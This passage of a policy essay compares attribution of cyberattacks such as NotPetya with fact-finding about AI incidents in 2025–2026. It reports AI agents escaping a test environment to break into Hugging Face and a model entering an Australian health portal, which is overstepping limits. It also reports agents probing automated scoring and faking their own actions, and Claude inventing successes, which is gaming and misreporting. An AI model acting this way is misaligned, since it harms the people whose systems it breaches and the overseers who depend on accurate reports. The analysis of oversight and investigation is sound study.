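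The useful part of that warning was the technical description, which would have been just as useful without Sandworm's name. The name may have persuaded some network owners to take the warning seriously, since a company that has heard of NotPetya has good reason to worry about the same hackers. The NotPetya statements came too late to warn anyone, and none gave network owners technical details they could use.

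The case that public attribution helps hold allies together is stronger. In April 2018 the EU condemned NotPetya without mentioning Russia. By July 2020 all its members had agreed to sanction the unit responsible, and in 2022 the EU blamed Russia directly for the attack on Viasat's satellite network. According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, NotPetya was also the first Sandworm operation for which governments publicly blamed anyone, and they did so more often for the group's later operations. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine surely did more than any attribution to unite European governments against Russia, but it cannot explain the sanctions of 2020. By then the EU's members had spent two years discussing evidence and procedures that few of them had considered before NotPetya.

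## Independent investigation as an alternative to naming by governments

When EU members weighed the evidence about NotPetya, some of them were judging an accusation they had already made. Under the alternative, an independent body would assess the evidence, with safeguards that the governments making the accusation in February 2018 did not offer. Its mandate would define what it could investigate, and it would publish its method before it had a suspect. The accused could respond before the report was published, and outsiders could check the report afterwards.

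Governments have used outside investigators for more than a century. The Hague Convention of 1899 provided for international commissions of inquiry, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens had promoted as a way to establish facts and gain time. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. Britain and Russia agreed to set up a commission, and Shany and Schmitt note that its task went beyond finding facts to deciding how much blame each person involved deserved. The commission concluded that the firing was unjustified, and Russia paid compensation. But Russia had consented to the inquiry and could hardly deny that the ships were its own.

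### The proposed bodies

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study that Microsoft paid for, contains the most detailed design for a cyber investigator, named the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Microsoft had proposed its own plan in *From Articulation to Implementation* (2016), and it published a rather different one in 2017, in *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an accountability mechanism in *A New Agenda for Peace*.

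| Proposal | Members | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, including people from the Security Council's five permanent members | Material from governments and companies, with peer review | Technical analysis, published only in some cases |
| Microsoft, 2017 | Mainly forensic experts, led by technology companies | Data pooled by companies, with help from government experts if needed; peer review | Report that no government could veto |
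| Davis and colleagues, 2017 | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations; no state representatives | Victims' data and material that others volunteer, weighed under published rules | Public report with a confidence level and any dissent |
| United Nations, 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

In a two-sentence proposal, Guterres called for an "independent multilateral accountability mechanism" for states' malicious use of cyberspace, and thought this mechanism could improve compliance with agreed norms and principles. Those norms are voluntary, so ignoring one is not in itself a legal breach.

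The RAND design is specific enough to follow through a case:

1. A victim asks for an investigation. Nobody else may ask, and the consortium can refuse.
2. The members decide whether to accept the case. A minority might be enough, as it is at the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can agree to hear an appeal.
3. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, examines the victim's records under a confidentiality agreement.
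4. Members analyse the evidence separately before they look for a common conclusion, and colleagues outside the team try to find fault with it.
5. The parties concerned see the main findings and have a fixed period to criticise them or submit more evidence.
6. The consortium publishes its conclusion and the evidence for it. If the members disagree, it publishes majority and minority opinions.

Because the members would do their analyses separately in the fourth step, agreement among them would be more informative, although they would all be examining the same victim's records.

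Davis and colleagues left governments out of the consortium for three reasons: governments often rely on evidence they will not publish, they make accusations for political purposes, and they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. Davis also told CyberScoop that including them would have been too difficult politically (*International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*). A body without states needs no treaty, so it could start work before the major powers reached any agreement.

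An independent consortium would lack access to government intelligence. States could volunteer information, but the consortium could not demand it, and in some cases it would have to announce that it could not reach a conclusion without government help. This might well have happened with NotPetya, because the consortium would probably have needed secret intelligence to identify Sandworm as part of the GRU.

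The rule that only victims can start a case may also prevent some investigations. Merck spent years in court against insurers who wanted to prove that Russia was behind its losses, so it had no reason to ask a panel of experts who was responsible. If a company's insurance excludes state cyber operations, requesting an investigation could mean paying for evidence against its own claim. Other victims, such as Ukrainian ministries, would not have had this concern.

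Neither Microsoft nor RAND wanted its proposed body to say whether an attack was unlawful. RAND's proposal, by Davis and colleagues, would not even let the body refer a case to the International Court of Justice, because that might look like a recommendation to prosecute. The Atlantic Council's 2014 proposal, which Eichensehr describes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), was the exception among the early ones. The American think tank proposed a council made up only of states, with a formal process for adjudicating the resulting disputes. The council would have dealt with both parts of a legal claim, who was responsible and whether the attack was unlawful, but states would have had to agree to be judged by one another.

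### Why states have not created one

In 2020 Shany and Schmitt knew of no concrete effort to build a full attribution mechanism. The nearest thing was the CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation had sponsored the year before to investigate sophisticated attacks, among other tasks. (Schmitt was on its advisory board.)

The states best able to help an independent investigator had the least to gain from one, since they already had capable agencies, allies and sanctions of their own. They also risked losing control over what was made public. The United States can choose which conclusions to announce, but an independent investigator could publish on its own schedule and would be as free to name the NSA as the GRU.

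Microsoft expected governments to resist giving an outside body the power to make politically charged findings, so it first proposed including experts from every region and from all the permanent members of the Security Council. The Russian government would find it harder to dismiss a report that Russian experts had helped to write. But a Russian expert on a NotPetya inquiry could also have obstructed it, especially if the members worked by consensus, which Microsoft thought desirable. The 2017 plan avoided this problem by keeping governments out of the membership, but it also gave up the authority their participation would have brought.

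Some lawyers doubted that a new body was needed. *The Digital Geneva Convention* (2019), a law journal article that critically appraised Microsoft's ideas, objected that the company had overlooked existing international legal mechanisms. However, Russia had not consented to any that could have decided a case about NotPetya.

The EU might have been willing to use an independent investigative body. Shany and Schmitt suggest that an official finding of responsibility could be useful to organisations that impose collective sanctions. If anyone challenged an EU sanctions listing in court, an outside investigator's report would be easier to produce than an ally's intelligence. That is a modest use for such an expensive body, and nobody has settled who would pay for it, a question Davis and colleagues barely discuss.

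### What the UN's permanent mechanism can do

In July 2025 UN members agreed to create their first permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism. It replaced a long series of temporary forums, including six groups of government experts since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. All 193 member states may take part.

The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security is a place for discussion and has no power to investigate an operation or name a culprit. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists the five subjects in its mandate as threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states with weaker capabilities. The Mechanism holds a plenary each year, has two thematic groups and will review its work every five years. Attribution can come up under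 several of the five subjects. Under one of the existing UN cyber norms, states should consider all the relevant information before they blame anyone for an incident, and they could use the Mechanism to agree on what that means in practice.

It could not apply such guidance to a case. CIPS's *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* (2025), a commentary from a Canadian research centre, describes an "accountability deficit" because states gave the Mechanism no specific way to hold anyone to account. The commentator advises ICT4Peace, which proposed its own remedy in 2020, but the description of the gap is accurate.

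The Mechanism spent much of 2026 on procedure. Its organisational session in March ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help run the discussions, after Iran and Russia requested changes to the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The first full plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July, one week after Britain, the EU and NATO had condemned Russia's cyber activities. Delegates from both sides attended, but the Mechanism offered neither side a way to have the charges examined. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account, reports that Moscow's delegation called for legally binding agreements and for improvements to the UN's directory of national contact points. Such a directory can at least help an accuser question the accused before going public. The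 thematic groups were not due to meet until December.

Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns on internet policy, warned that the Mechanism's commitment to consensus could slow its work or weaken its ambitions if members took consensus to mean unanimity. A unanimity rule would do worse than delay attribution, because an accused state could block the creation of any procedure that might be used against it.

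### How investigators named culprits in Syria

In at least one comparable field, chemical weapons, states have given investigators the power to name a culprit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors and laboratories, and most countries belong to the treaty it oversees, the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the UN and OPCW experts who went to Syria in 2013 did not yet have that power. They had authority to determine only whether someone had used chemical weapons.

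In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism to fill this gap. It could investigate an incident only after an OPCW fact-finding mission had concluded that someone had used, or probably used, chemicals as weapons. By October 2017 it had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including the release of sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April, and Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed the renewal of their mandate three times within a month, and the mechanism closed in November.

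Besides evidence, the joint mechanism therefore needed an earlier mission to establish that a chemical attack had occurred, and it needed all five permanent members of the Security Council to tolerate the investigation whenever its mandate came up for renewal. Russia accepted the investigation at first but withdrew its support as the conclusions against Syria accumulated.

In March 2018, a few weeks after accusing Russia over NotPetya, Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy and his daughter in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Looking for a way to avoid the Council, Britain asked the OPCW to check its analysis. Shany and Schmitt point out that Britain did not need the help, since the OPCW merely confirmed what British laboratories had found, and some twenty partners had begun expelling Russian diplomats before the results arrived. But the confirmation made Britain's claim about the poison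 more credible. Britain could not have sought similar confirmation for NotPetya, because no comparable organisation existed to examine the malware.

The OPCW confirmed the type of poison used in Salisbury but did not say who had used it. In June 2018 Britain's foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, asked the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. He argued that this required no change to the Convention. The text gave him some support, since it requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Russia argued that attribution went beyond what the Convention allowed.

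OPCW members voted on the proposal, which would have faced a veto in the Security Council. The Convention requires two-thirds of those voting to approve matters of substance. The members approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, or 77 per cent, and the OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

The team could investigate incidents that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely and that the joint mechanism had not resolved. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. Syria refused to deal with the team, so the investigators used samples, interviews, satellite images and other material they could get elsewhere. In April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

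The investigators also stated in their report that they had no authority to convict anyone or to make a final ruling that Syria had violated the Convention. The member states judged for themselves whether it had, and in April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation. This comes much closer to a finding than anything governments did about NotPetya, because investigators used a published standard to establish who was responsible, a body with authority over the treaty acted on their conclusions, and the accused government could not veto either step.

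Syria could keep the OPCW's team away from places the team wanted to inspect, but much of the evidence of a cyberattack is on the victims' computers, so a cyber investigator would have an easier task in that respect. Creating such an investigator would not necessarily require the Security Council's approval. In December 2016 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 105 to 15 to establish a body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria for use in prosecutions.

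But investigators in Syria also had a clear rule to apply, because the Convention bans every use of chemical weapons. Once they knew that a member's air force had dropped sarin, little legal dispute remained. No treaty bans destructive malware in the same way. If a cyber team had proved that the GRU released NotPetya, Britain and the Netherlands would still have disagreed about whether the attack violated any state's sovereignty.

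### Attribution by companies and researchers

For now, a loose mixture of governments, companies and independent researchers does the attribution work that an international body might do. Eichensehr thinks this arrangement has underrated advantages and would want to keep them even if states created such a body.

One advantage of independent investigation is speed. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in June 2016, almost four months before the American government did. Other companies confirmed the conclusion within weeks, and the sanctions and indictments came later. None of these companies had to wait for the most hesitant participant to agree, as governments making a joint attribution may have to. Companies are also under less pressure to delay an accusation until they are ready to act on it, whereas a government that names a culprit must expect questions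 about what it will do next.

Private investigators also take cases that governments avoid. Western governments have concentrated on disruptive attacks and the theft of business secrets, but Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, accused the United Arab Emirates in 2016 of spying on a human rights advocate.

Eichensehr's most important argument is that attribution is more credible when several governments and companies do it than when one international body does. Sceptical security specialists may ignore a short government statement but accept a detailed report from a company they respect, while foreign ministries may care more about what another government thinks. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to expose each other's mistakes, whereas everyone who relied on a single international body would share its errors. Kaspersky's exposure of the false clue in Olympic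 Destroyer supports her on this point.

Eichensehr concedes that firms also benefit from making accusations, since catching a foreign intelligence service brings favourable press coverage. Several companies have warned the American government before publishing, and the government reportedly gave Mandiant information that it used in its 2013 report on Chinese military hackers. Readers in China could reasonably question whether such a report is private. Eichensehr would also like governments to share intelligence beyond their close allies, so that more countries could confirm an attribution.

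Companies may also be reluctant to accuse their customers. Microsoft acknowledged in 2016 that an attacking state may be a customer, so even a private accusation could have serious consequences for business. This would bias the public record more by leading companies to withhold reports than by leading them to make false accusations, and outsiders cannot count the withheld reports. Microsoft at first kept private its conclusion that Iran was behind the French refrigerator attacks, although many things besides business could explain that. Microsoft would also have been an awkward investigator of NotPetya because the malware used a flaw in Windows.

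Even honest companies are limited in what they can find out. Securelist's *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, which Kaspersky staff wrote with policy scholars, explains that each company sees mainly its own customers' computers. Private firms usually have no legal power to find out who paid for a server. More hackers now use freely available tools, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its malware.

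Kaspersky has an interest in the subject, as a Russian company whose software the American government has banned from its own computers. The RAND study proposed to deal with such ties by mixing companies from different countries, and named Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and China's Huawei as possible members. That helps only if the companies are willing to publish conclusions their own governments dislike. Kaspersky did so to some extent in 2017, when it linked BadRabbit to the hackers behind NotPetya. Its statement is stronger evidence than the same statement from an American firm, because Kaspersky had more to lose by making it. But the statement concerned only the hacking group. In *Securelist*, Kaspersky's staff and the scholars treat identifying the people behind a group as political attribution, which they leave to governments.

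## How the facts of AI incidents have been established so far

AI developers have been less cautious than Kaspersky's staff about naming governments. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic could describe the campaign because it had a record of what the hackers asked for and what Claude did.

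NotPetya left copies of itself on thousands of victims' computers, where anyone could study them. By contrast, the most capable AI models mostly run on computers that their developers own or rent, so the fullest record of what a model did is usually in the developer's logs, while outsiders see only the damage, if they notice it.

### A developer accuses a state

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the campaign's discovery to mid-September. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It concluded that the attackers, a group it labelled GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

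Anthropic was in a good position to judge how much Claude had done, because it could count and time the requests. Its accusation against China is harder to assess. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company made the attribution with "high confidence", but Anthropic's 13-page report doesn't explain why. It names no Chinese agency or military unit, gives no internet addresses and identifies none of the victims. It says the hackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, which would not have helped identify them. Anthropic may have had better evidence, perhaps from account records or from the authorities it contacted, but its report gives outsiders far less to check than Mandiant's report on APT1 did.

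The logs had weaknesses even as a record of the hacking. Claude often exaggerated its successes to the hackers and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An investigator who believed the logs would have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic says it validated the successful break-ins, but acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude.

Others relied on the report despite the missing evidence. In December 2025 The Future Society, a nonprofit, gathered 36 experts from 12 countries to discuss AI incidents. Its account of the meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, states as fact that "state-sponsored bad actors" had begun using AI for autonomous espionage, and links to Anthropic's announcement. It does not mention China but repeats the claim that a state was involved, which is the part outsiders could least easily check.

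By September 2026 Anthropic was warning that attribution was becoming harder. Investigators have often treated a skilful operation as a sign that a government was behind it. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company's view that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal", because AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a skilled team. In the same report, Anthropic was careful about a case that seemed to involve Russia, describing the hacker's behaviour as aligned with Russian state espionage and similar to behaviour linked to a known group.

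### OpenAI identifies its own agents

In a July 2026 case, the developer was itself responsible for the attack. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Some of them left the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

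The public learned who was responsible eight days after the attack ended, whereas the Western accusation over NotPetya took more than seven months. OpenAI's admission was also better evidence than most accusations, because a company has little reason to confess to an attack it did not commit. But a company that admits responsibility can still leave out details that make it look worse.

Hugging Face had its own evidence and published a technical account of what the agents had done on its systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that outside forensic specialists helped the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on the account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Readers could compare Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's. But Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI's network, so only OpenAI knew how many agents had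 taken part, what instructions they had and what they had done beforehand.

OpenAI's records of that earlier activity went back to May, when agents began leaving each other messages. An internal team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several of them. Hugging Face could not have learned of these missed warnings from its own evidence.

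### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of the attack. It had also invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented their conclusions on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

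This was the most thorough outside investigation of any AI case described here, but the investigators still got less than METR had asked for in its late July proposal for such inquiries. The Decoder described the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| Subject | METR's proposal | Terms of the OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Broad access for outside experts | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, for study only in its offices |
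| The models involved | Investigators can run them | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Causes of the misbehaviour | Analysis of the models' training | Out of scope |
| Wider pattern of incidents | Part of the inquiry | Out of scope |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. None were about whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether anyone had broken a law. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, so the investigators could not examine how agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this later compromise probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on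 a short leash*.

Within these limits, the investigators tested what OpenAI gave them. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of individual agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected that this left gaps, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set for the third visit. To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This was a sensible way to look for missing records, though OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

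OpenAI originally invited the team for two days but the team ended up with six, and Cotra told reporters that its view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time. The final report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but the investigators concluded that most of the effort went into finding out how the automated scoring worked.

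Two problems would make any similar investigation difficult. The first is that an agent may be able to falsify the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own actions. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones.

There was also too much material for three people to read. They had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as "not confident" that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage, and Wijk said the model's main fault was that it was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Using another developer's model would have removed the worry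 that a model involved in the attack was helping to investigate it, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, and their openness about this influence makes the report easier to trust. But investigators with a legal power to demand records would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

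Because both reports relied on OpenAI's data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would have been. OpenAI used the investigators' work in preparing its report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out on the day of publication that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

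Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thought outsiders should get better access. She argued that if outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, they should be able to examine AI systems too. OpenAI called the collaboration "an important precedent", and the investigators also praised the company's openness. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI was more open than it had to be but also set the limits of that openness itself.

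### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model could not get the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, read internal files and login credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen medical records or data about individual patients.

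OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month and raised it at the UN General Assembly.

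OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If Australia, a Five Eyes member, could miss this kind of intrusion, a country with a weaker cyber agency probably could too.

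Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. This has some merit, since early reports are often wrong, but the delay also kept the Australian government from looking for its own evidence while the traces were fresh. Kwon promised that the company would now give notice even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, a week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

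By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, a search of about 50 petabytes of data that cost more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could afford such a search, and none could begin one without access to OpenAI's records. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. The committee had little choice but to accept this claim, though it may well be true.

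OpenAI admitted the breach, so the Australian government did not have to prove who was responsible, but in October it was still considering whether the breach violated Australian law. Unlike in the NotPetya case, the law of state responsibility has little bearing here, because OpenAI is a private company and nobody suggested that its model was acting for the American government. National laws on hacking often depend on what a person knew or intended, and Kwon described the breach as accidental.

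### Washington accuses six Chinese companies

The most prominent official accusation about AI in 2026 came from the American government and concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

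In February, Lawfare reports, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said their models had been copied. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House followed in April with a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The September advisory was much more detailed. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, noted that the advisory listed which models each company had copied and described how the companies had disguised their requests. It also included warning signs for American developers, such as accounts used without the breaks a human customer would take, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

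The advisory's claims are detailed enough to check, and some are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several campaigns into one list. They also include GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model for anyone to download and adapt. Such slips don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the entries are not all equally well established.

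Anthropic and OpenAI own the records of who sent requests to Claude and GPT. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published more of its own figures, accusing seven Chinese developers and saying that operators affiliated with Alibaba had at their peak sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The company and the agencies broadly agreed, but if the agencies were working from Anthropic's logs, their agreement is little extra evidence. The NSA may also have had secret intelligence, and would probably have needed it to judge what the Chinese government knew, since a list of customer accounts could hardly show that.

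The claim about the Chinese government is modest, even if correct. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent on the scale American intelligence analysts use, and awareness falls short of the instruction, direction or control that legal attribution would normally require. The advisory accuses the companies of breaking the American developers' terms of use. These are private contracts, so a breach might give Anthropic a claim against a customer but would not give the United States a claim against China.

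China rejected the accusation the next day. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry said the charge had no evidence or legal basis. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models. It also accused American security agencies of intervening on behalf of private business. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's threat of "resolute countermeasures", presumably meaning retaliation in general.

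Russia only denied releasing NotPetya, whereas China called the American charge groundless and also defended distillation. The American and Chinese governments therefore disagree about both whether the conduct happened and whether it was wrong. The United States accepts in its advisory that distillation is legitimate in AI research, but objects to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of contract. The Chinese commerce ministry's reply, as The National Law Review summarises it, does not address these objections. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

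No other government signed the advisory, although agencies from thirteen countries had signed the one on Salt Typhoon a year earlier. The agencies that issued the later advisory wanted allied nations to share information about distillation, so they were not trying to exclude allies altogether. One plausible reason for the difference is that the victims were all American companies defending a commercial lead, and allies whose own businesses benefit from cheap Chinese models would have had less reason to join.

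### Who held the records

The four cases differ in almost every respect except where the most important evidence was.

| Case | Who reported it first | Who held the main records | Response of the accused | Rule named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | None in Anthropic's report | None |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI named its own agents | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's records of its own systems | OpenAI admitted it | None; METR's questions did not cover legality |
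| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI admitted it and apologised | Australian law, under review in October |
| Distillation, from 2024 | American developers, then three US agencies | American developers, with any secret US intelligence | China rejected the charge | Developers' terms of use |

No group of governments made a joint finding in any of the four cases. In two, there was little need for one to identify who was responsible, because OpenAI had admitted that it was. In the other two, a second government could not have added much without access to an American company's logs or to American intelligence.

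Developers' logs can be better evidence than anything investigators had about NotPetya. METR's team could read how the agents reasoned as they decided to join the attack, whereas nobody outside Russia is known to have a comparable record of what the GRU's officers were thinking. But the developer decides whether anyone else sees the logs. A company that uses its logs to confess is acting against its own interest, so what it does disclose deserves some trust. Anthropic was using its logs to accuse its attackers and competitors, which calls for more caution even if everything it published was accurate.

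Control over the logs also makes it hard to know how common such incidents are. METR documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, after four large developers gave it access to non-public information. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, said in an interview quoted in The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies did not have to report such incidents. Australia was considering a reporting requirement, and OpenAI told the October inquiry that it would welcome one.

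Some of the experts The Future Society gathered in 2025 wanted company reporting to be mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. Reporting would give governments the facts sooner, but the experts doubted that most regulators had the expertise to interpret what developers disclosed or the legal authority to act on it. The Future Society's account of the meeting leaves open whether a disclosure should have automatic legal consequences or only add to the evidence.

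## Whether coordinated attribution could establish breaches of AI red lines

When a company discloses what its model did, legal consequences follow only if the conduct broke a rule. The rules campaigners most want are AI red lines, absolute limits on what AI systems may do, be used for or be built to do. If governments adopted some, they would need a way to establish that someone had crossed one. They already know one method, joint accusation, which they used over NotPetya. The main red-line proposals don't mention it, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation from the cyber cases.

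### The proposals

Scientists published an early list in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of AI researchers, contains five limits. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
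- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The scientists also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits.

A broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Z.ai, one of the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation. The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot switch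 off, but they endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Its organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would define red lines. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) urged the chairs to include them in the official outcome. But in late September the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, was still calling on governments to open negotiations. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

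AI red lines have some political support. CeSIA and its partners welcomed a September statement by more than 27 heads of state and government that AI should remain under human control. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines the same month, and Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification.

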